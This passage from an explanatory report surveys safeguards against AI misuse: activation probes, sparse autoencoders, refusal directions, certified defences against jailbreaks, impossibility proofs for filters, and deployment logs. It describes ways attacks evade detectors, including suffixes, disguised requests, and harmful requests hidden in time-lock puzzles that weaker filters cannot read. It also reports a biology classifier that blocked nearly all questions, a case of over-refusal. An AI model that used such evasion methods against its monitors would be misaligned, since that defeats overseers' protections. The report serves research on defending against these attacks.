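The saving in compute is clear. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The final system also refuses very few requests. Wrongful refusals must make up less than 0.05% of traffic, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. But the probe didn't lower the refusal rate, since the two systems in the middle of the table have no probe and refused slightly less.

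The evidence that the final system is more robust is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as the strongest of the four. Its rate of vulnerabilities is the lowest, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would be about 48%. These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they aren't, so the evidence is weaker still. The payments and target questions also changed between some of the tests. It is reasonable to conclude that the probe made the system about eight times cheaper to run than the two-stage system, with no visible loss of robustness.

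Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, which had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A probe can do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by training probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and then changing the kind of input. They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in this field are hard to tell from legitimate ones. People defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it.

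They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. Some of the test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. In other tests, another model had disguised the harmful request. These are the error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to act as a classifier:

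| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
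| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The probe in the top row missed nearly every long attack because it averages over the whole prompt. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest running average fixes this, but a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has many passages that could score high by accident, so false alarms on long prompts rise from 0.5% to 13.6%. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low on long prompts.

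It still missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks and 26% of attacks that build up over several turns. Testing it only on short, plain requests would have given a miss rate of 8.6%.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of 100 short attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, or 77 for each attack caught. Kramár and colleagues therefore consider relying on the probe alone only when it is confident and sending uncertain cases to a language model. By their estimate, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap.

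The study also claims that one of the new probes outperforms all the language models, but its own results contradict this. On the researchers' weighted error measure, that probe scored 2.50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The probes are still worth using because they come close to these scores at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Attackers can also target the internal monitor itself, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

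### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, which may not be harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open-weight models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but it fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.4% to 7.5%, and a probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench collection.

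To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first tried a much simpler method, which counts words and short phrases without using any data from inside the model. It scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, mostly above 95%, so the original task could evidently be solved from vocabulary alone.

They then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harmful content but keep the grammar. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that recognised harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When the researchers reworded these prompts so that they no longer sounded like AdvBench, the figure rose to 96%. The probe had apparently learned to detect AdvBench's phrasing. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged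 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

These results reveal serious flaws in the probes tested, but they don't show that every probe works this way. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, and nothing in it would have taught a probe that a harmless question can sound like an attack. Kramár and colleagues included such questions in training, and their selected probe wrongly flagged only 6.7% of new ones. But a developer can include only the kinds of such questions that somebody has thought of.

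Even when a probe passes tests like these, its clean results have the same limits as any other classifier's. Because it reads activations instead of text, it takes less compute to run and misses different things, but that alone is no reason to trust it on unfamiliar inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped to get that reason by building detectors from concepts a person could name. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so its value means little to a reader. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a small network that converts a model's activations h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

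f = φ(W₁h + b₁), and h ≈ W₂f + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers set in training, and φ is a function that sets weak signals to zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature responded only to harmful intent, a detector based on it should not be affected by incidental differences in wording.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea and published negative results in March 2025. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some detectors used a single feature and others up to 50. The team compared all of them with an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations.

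The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. With five or more features, the sparse detectors were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones. The team had expected the probe to win on familiar prompts and the sparse detectors to win on new ones, since a detector with only a few features has less room to pick up accidental patterns. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, citing this experiment and similar failures elsewhere.

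A linear probe did very well here but very badly in the study by Wang and colleagues, probably largely because the data was prepared differently. The DeepMind team removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. It also trained the probe on prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. This explanation is still a guess, because the two studies also used different models and test prompts.

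The autoencoder did help with that preparation, because the team learned from its features that the original probe could have relied on formatting quirks such as closing brackets. This was a modest audit of the training data. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

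Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's framing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts. He added that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability, so its success isn't evidence for the value of understanding models. A member of the team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a method that does this worse than a simple probe has failed at something important. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence about which detector to build, but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help anyone understand a model.

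A small study shows that readable rules are still far from replacing ordinary classifiers. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.2 1B. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to use, and 134 of those responded to meaningful content. They built blocking rules from these 134. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of the features respond strongly to the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. Llama Guard, an ordinary classifier of similar size, caught 39.2% of harmful prompts and blocked no harmless ones.

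A person can read the rule, but it explains less than it seems to because each of the 134 features responded to several categories of harm. An auditor who sees a block can tell that something suspicious was present, but not much about what it was.

### Explaining a refusal

An explanation of a model's behaviour can support assurance only if it meets three conditions that a detector doesn't have to meet. Researchers must show that the mechanism it describes causes the behaviour. A detector can rely on a signal that only accompanies the behaviour, but changing that signal won't change the behaviour. The explanation must also cover all the mechanisms that matter and remain true when someone attacks the model.

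Work on refusal directions has gone a fair way towards showing cause. A direction here is a pattern across many activations, and researchers find it by subtraction. In the version that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes, the calculation for each layer is

refusal direction = average activations on refused prompts − average activations on answered prompts

If two activations average 2 and 1 on refused prompts but 0.5 and 1 on answered ones, the direction is (1.5, 0), because only the first activation's average differs. This shows only a correlation, so researchers test for causation by changing the activations along the direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, credits Arditi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it made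 models refuse harmless ones.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and some pairs were close to 0. When the researchers removed a direction, other components of refusal remained. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a multidimensional cone of directions that affect refusal. The single-direction account therefore passes the causal check but doesn't cover every mechanism. A developer can't establish how robust a model's refusals are by showing that attacks leave one direction intact, because the attacks could still affect the other mechanisms.

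A finding that *Minionese* attributes to Zhao and colleagues (2025) may be more useful in practice. Models seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. This would explain why a probe can catch requests that refusal training lets through, and it gives developers a better reason to use both than simply having an extra safeguard. It doesn't show that every jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal in place.

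### Audits and the reliability of interpretations

Auditors can also use a model's internals to look for weaknesses that ordinary prompts would miss. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) audited eight open-weight models with two interpretability methods and obtained harmful answers to between 0% and 94% of 100 test requests, depending on the model and the method. The two methods often gave very different results for the same model. For the smaller of two Phi-4 models, the first method succeeded on 1% of requests and the second on 67%. For the larger, the first succeeded on 55% and the second on 0%, so an auditor who used only one method could have passed one of the two models.

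A high figure in such an audit shows that the model can still produce harmful answers and that its refusals are easy to disrupt internally. This matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because someone trying to misuse a hosted model can only send it text. A low figure shows that one method failed, much like a red-team exercise that finds no weaknesses.

Interpretations also have to hold when the wording changes. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five small open-weight models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026). They recorded the 20 most active features for a sentence and for a reworded version, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Besides sparse autoencoders, they tested transcoders, which imitate one step of a model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In one example, the strongest features pointed to someone growing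 a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they pointed to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

After a full paraphrase, the least stable combination, a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, kept about 5 of its top 20 features on average across layers, while the most stable kept about 14. The near-total loss emphasised in the study comes from the worst layer of the least stable combination. Some of the changes in features may be correct, because the researchers took synonyms from a dictionary database, and a synonym for one sense of a word can alter the meaning of the sentence.

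Testing paraphrases can reveal instability but can't show that no worse paraphrase exists. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated how many of the top 20 features must stay in the top 20 under any rewording within a defined set of changes. For an autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee only two or three, though the true number may be higher. Retraining the autoencoder to follow the model more closely under rewording cut the largest error they couldn't rule out by about 90%, but hardly increased the number of features they could guarantee.

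They suspect that the instability comes partly from the model itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, and a faithful interpretation of an unstable model should also be unstable. In that case, better interpretability tools would give auditors an accurate view of a safeguard that still couldn't be trusted. The guarantees also cover only models of up to about two billion parameters, and Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because their method can't yet follow a set of reworded inputs through a whole model.

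## Formal guarantees and their limits

Researchers have built mathematical guarantees, called certificates, like Ladner and Althoff's for safeguards against jailbreaks. To interpret a certificate, a reader has to know what property it guarantees, for which inputs, and under what assumptions.

Suppose an engineer proves that a school's homework assistant never prints a line from the exam answer file in reply to a message of up to 200 characters from a pupil's account. The proof assumes that the login system works. A pupil could still get the answers by sending 300 characters, borrowing a teacher's account, or asking the assistant to put the answers in different words. The proof would still be correct, because it doesn't cover any of these cases.

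Some certificates cover every input in a set, so an attacker who stays inside the set can't succeed, however long they search. Others are probabilistic and put an upper bound on how often the safeguard fails on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so a probabilistic certificate gives much less assurance against them.

### Erase-and-check

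In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) presented what they call the first certified defence against adversarial prompts. It covers attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. They cite earlier work in which a 20-token suffix made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 comply with up to 84% of harmful requests.

Erase-and-check is a defence that uses a filter to label text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

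Suppose an attacker adds 12 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request of 15 tokens. Once the program has deleted 12 tokens, it is left with the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the 12 tokens were. The program can therefore cover every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens with 21 checks, although nobody could ever list all those suffixes. As an inequality, for every suffix up to the maximum length,

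share of attacked requests blocked ≥ share of unaltered requests the filter flags

The right-hand side doesn't involve any attacks, so the certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to act as a filter, and it flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. They also trained a much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, for the task, and it flagged all 120 of the AdvBench requests kept for testing. The certified detection rates are therefore 92% and 100%.

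The proof covers every suffix, but both figures are averages over requests. An attacker who finds one of the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses doesn't need a suffix. DistilBERT's 100% comes from 120 requests, so by the rule of three its true miss rate on similar requests could be as high as 2.5%. DistilBERT had also been trained on other AdvBench requests, and Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on that collection could learn its phrasing instead of how to recognise harm. If DistilBERT did the same, it and erase-and-check would both miss harmful requests phrased in other ways. The guarantee doesn't cover translations or rewordings.

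The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the counts are:

| Attack covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

The third count is the sum of 1 for the whole prompt, 100 ways to delete one token, 4,950 ways to delete two and 161,700 ways to delete three.

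Every extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly block about 2% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 0.021), and 166,751 checks would block practically all of them. In practice, false alarms are far from independent, because the shortened versions of a prompt are so alike. With up to six deletions anywhere in the prompt, the DistilBERT version wrongly blocked only one of 120 harmless prompts. It took 28 seconds per prompt on a single graphics processor. These prompts were presumably much shorter than 100 tokens, because a 100-token prompt would need about a billion checks, too many to run in that time.

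Even with a perfect filter, a certificate that covers one added word anywhere in a prompt would cause some false alarms. The defence would have to block the sensible question "How do I not burn down my house?" because removing "not" turns it into a request for help with arson.

Kumar and colleagues also tested variants that need less computation. When DistilBERT checked only the full prompt, 20-token suffixes designed to fool it got past every time. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions as well raised detection to over 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. This seems a good trade-off for most uses, but the certificate no longer applies, because the program may skip the version with the whole suffix removed.

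### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another way to get a certificate, by making random changes to the prompt and taking the majority result. SmoothLLM, an early version for language models, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most copies don't produce a harmful answer, the system returns a safe one. Suffix attacks depend on exact strings of characters, so random changes tend to break them.

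*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the certificate formally. If α is the chance that a randomly changed copy does not produce a harmful answer, and there are N copies, then

chance that the attack fails = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and α = 0.7, the attack fails 92% of the time, so the vote does better than a single copy. With α = 0.4, it fails only 25% of the time, so the vote does worse.

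The original proof puts a value on α by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. If 70% of copies have at least k changed characters, α is at least 0.7 under the old assumption. Under the new one, with ε at 0.2, α is only guaranteed to be at least 0.56, and the guaranteed chance of stopping the attack with 11 copies falls from 92% to 66%.

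The new assumption is more believable, but someone has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the certificate applies only to attacks about as fragile as those. It may not cover a persuasive request in plain English, which can still work with many typing errors.

Deleting tokens at random requires no assumption about how fragile an attack is. Suppose an attacker replaces five tokens of a 100-token prompt. The defence makes many copies of the prompt, each keeping only ten tokens at random, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. About 58% of the copies will contain none of the attacker's tokens, so the attack can change the outcome for at most 42% of them. If the model refuses 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it must refuse at least 53% of the copies of the altered one, so refusal still wins the vote.

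The model has to judge a prompt from a tenth of its words, which is hard. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, therefore train the model on such fragments and delete words only from the user's part of the prompt. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of suffix-style attacks found by automated search from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The 1.2% was measured in tests and is not guaranteed. The certificate covers only prompts that differ from the original by a limited number of tokens, and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

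### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

A developer that can't prove a guarantee for every input can still bound the average failure rate over a stated distribution, using confidence methods like those described earlier. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output for a given configuration of the system. The bound holds with a probability that the developer chooses. The developer can also set an acceptable level of risk and use the method to find configurations that stay below it.

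A developer who tests many configurations and keeps the best may just have picked a lucky one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this when choosing the instructions for a model that acts as a guardrail. If one set of instructions misses none of 1,000 harmful test prompts, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 0.3%. With 50 candidates, the 5% allowance for error is divided equally among them, and the limit rises to 0.7%. If no candidate qualifies, the method selects none.

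Such guarantees are easiest to get when a model's underlying error rate is already low compared with the target, which is when they matter least. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold for when a model should answer. In tests on new datasets, the underlying error rate was always at least 40%, and the fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. A version that adjusted itself during use came closer to the target, but only by declining to answer more often.

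The paper covers tasks such as answering factual questions, not misuse. Misuse would probably be even harder, because developers want very low failure rates and attackers keep changing the kind of prompt they use.

### Guarantees for model judges

Models also grade most safety tests, and they can miss many successful attacks, as FAR.AI's grader did. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives upper limits on how often such a grader is wrong.

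Developers often adapt a judge to their own rules by training it on labelled examples. A judge with millions of adjustable numbers could fit those examples by accident, so its accuracy on them proves little. If the adaptation takes only a few bits to write down, there are few possible adaptations, and it is unlikely that one of them fits a large set of examples by luck. Roughly speaking,

certified error = error on the examples + a penalty that grows with (bits in the adaptation ÷ number of examples)

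Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing guardrail models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Their smallest adaptation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard takes 80 bits, as much as ten letters of ordinary text. LoRA, a standard retraining method that needs little compute, produced adaptations of between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled exchanges, the models adapted with LoRA had a certified error of 100%, which is no guarantee. The tiny adaptations had a certified error of between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model, with 95% confidence. Their error rate in the test was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

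These results are strong for this kind of mathematics. The method gave meaningful limits with only 792 examples, and developers can use the same examples for training and certification. But with 300,000 examples the penalty is small, so most of the 17% to 23% on BeaverTails is the judges' actual error rate.

A certified error limit of 17% is far too high for grading a red-team exercise. If a judge with that limit reports an attack success rate of 2%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 19%. The limit also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so a judge could stay within it while missing most successful attacks, if those were rare.

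The guarantee also assumes that the certification examples come from the same distribution as the exchanges the judge will grade later. The model that produces the answers, its instructions, and the mix of prompts must all stay the same. Lamb and colleagues point out that the mix can include adversarial prompts, but a red team that invents a new kind of attack changes it. The certificate then no longer applies, although this is when the organisers most need to trust the judge.

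### Certificates for long conversations

Even a good certificate for single prompts weakens quickly over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the calculation that if a model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least p in each turn, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to about 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50.

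To get better figures, the researchers group similar moments in a conversation and certify turns that stay within a group separately from turns that move between groups. In one worked example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%. They also consider models that tend to keep a margin of safety from one turn to the next. If a model does so with probability 0.98 per turn, the guarantee stays at or above 90% for five turns. They prove that without some such structure the guarantee can't be improved in general, because pᵏ is exact for some systems.

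In tests of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of conversations that stayed safe exceeded the certified share by 19 to 30 percentage points, even against attacks that escalate gradually. This is reassuring about the calculation, but the certificate covers only attackers who change at most a few characters (five in the main tests) in each reference message, not those who escalate gradually. The researchers also estimated the safety margin by sampling instead of proving it, and judged safety largely from refusal phrases and a list of keywords.

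### Limits on any filter outside the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. The proof starts from any source of varied, innocent prompts and constructs a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell from the innocent ones.

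The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. The best-known kind asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r and take the remainder t times, one after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77 (7 × 11), the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker knows that exponents can be reduced using (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker only has to work out 2⁴. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

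In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking text. The constructed model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a faster filter does not, and without the solution the text looks like any other. Erase-and-check wouldn't help, because its filter would not recognise the request.

Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter with much more computing power fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key. They describe harmful outputs that no efficient filter can recognise, even one that runs for longer than the model. They prove similar barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

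The theorem proves that such models exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is in practice.

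The result depends on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, since people could use the filter instead. This makes sense if the model is untrustworthy, but in misuse the untrustworthy party is the user, so a developer could sensibly pay to run a second copy of the same model as a filter. Output filters may also work better than the theorem suggests, because a novice needs instructions that a person can read, and a filter can usually read them too.

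In practice, the result means that a filter that uses little compute may miss a request that a more capable model can decode. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that intelligence and judgment can't be separated. The proof concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes such as those of Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody has proved that probes succeed where outside filters fail, but probes at least have access to what the model has decoded.

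### Harm that is hard to define

Every certificate so far relies on someone else's definition of harm, and the proof can't correct errors in that definition. In erase-and-check, a request counts as harmful if the filter flags it. Lamb and colleagues treat an answer as harmful if the dataset labels it that way.

A definition that covers only one message at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. Suppose the school proves that its homework assistant never states an answer to next month's exam, which has 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A pupil asks whether a certain topic is worth revising, then whether a certain date is a common mistake. Two honest yes-or-no replies are enough to pick one option out of four, so 40 harmless-looking replies could give away the whole exam even though the proof is correct.

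The school could instead try to prove something about the whole conversation, but it would first have to define how much a pupil may learn. This is harder to define for weapons, because a fact that is harmless to one person may be the one another still needs to build a weapon. A proof about one conversation also wouldn't stop forty pupils from asking one question each. Liu and colleagues certify whole conversations, but their method needs a rule that marks each point in the conversation as safe or unsafe, and it doesn't cover requests spread over several accounts.

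### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to define harm mathematically and prove that a system will not cause it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

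They first point to the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They then compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

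Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also argues that using a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that it matches the real world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to use in proofs.

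Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45, and that bound may be enough to prove that nothing will boil. Engineers can therefore handle uncertainty by making the model more conservative. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can include probabilities.

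However, a model cautious enough to allow for everything a reader might do with chemistry advice would have to treat most such advice as dangerous. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a cautious but useful model of human psychology, and the same question applies to misuse. Hatfield-Dodds also commented on the post, calling the programme "vaporware" and saying he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

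The two sides disagree less about machines that make DNA. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed formal proofs of safety for these machines. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant something much simpler, in which a safety board would list the permitted sequences and a "gatekeeper" would ensure that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would concern only the gatekeeper, however complicated the AI system was.

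This answers the objection about size, and an engineer could plausibly prove such a property. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and researchers who needed a new one would have to wait for approval. The approach also works only where harm must pass through a machine with a short list of permitted actions. A chatbot's answers go directly to a person, and nobody can list every permitted sentence. Hatfield-Dodds considers the approach suited to well-understood, closed domains, which excludes ordinary language. Ammann's own examples of current or near-term uses are aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles.

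Formal methods could still protect the ordinary software around a model, and might have prevented the programming error in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty. Engineers already know how to prove precise statements about small programs, such as "the system releases no token after a flag", but that proof would not show that the classifier flags the right answers.

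## Evidence from models in use

A developer can watch how a classifier performs once people are using the model, though nobody can prove that it flags the right answers. One school did not learn that its homework assistant would reveal exam answers until pupils had started using it.

Once released, a popular model may have millions of users, so even a tiny share with bad intentions could outnumber any red team. The Constitutional Classifiers bounty, by comparison, had 183 active participants. Attackers also learn from one another. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used components from public forums and code repositories. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find these components in about fifteen minutes. Deployment also shows how often safeguards interfere with ordinary work, which is hard to estimate before release because nobody knows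 what people will ask.

Systematic data from real use are scarce. Bengio and colleagues say this is partly because models are released so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

### Classifier logs

A developer can record every request that a classifier blocks. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, because one session may contain many requests. For example, a classifier that blocks one request in 400 would interrupt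 about 5% of sessions with 20 requests each.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, reviewers have to read a sample of the sessions the classifier interrupted. Suppose it interrupts 50,000 sessions out of a million. Reviewers read 500 of these, chosen at random, and judge 480 harmless. The classifier therefore interrupted about 48,000 harmless sessions, or 4.8% of the total, and the sample is large enough to make this estimate fairly precise.

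Sampling works much less well for successful attacks. If 20 of the other 950,000 sessions contained one, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 19% chance of including any of them. Undetected successes don't appear in the log of blocked requests, so a fall in blocked attacks could mean either that attackers have given up or that they have found a way past the defences. The developer can search old conversations again with a slower, more accurate classifier, but this won't find attacks that both classifiers miss.

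Even the false-alarm rate depends on what the developer meant to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these requests the safety margin. At Fable 5's release in June 2026, the margin for biology was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost every biology question.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company changed its classifier to flag fewer harmless uses. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the exempt uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The update came on 7 August, about two months after Fable 5's release, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

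Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because Anthropic considers them dual-use, meaning they could serve good or harmful purposes. Anthropic doesn't count these handovers as false positives, but a virologist working on a vaccine would reasonably call them over-refusal. The company says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for the harmful requests it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% comes from identifying harmful requests more accurately and how much from letting more requests through.

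### Investigators, bounty hunters and outsiders

An investigator who reviews a whole account can notice a pattern that a classifier misses in single requests, but the text often doesn't show what the user intends. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask similar questions, and Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Developers may know little about either. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

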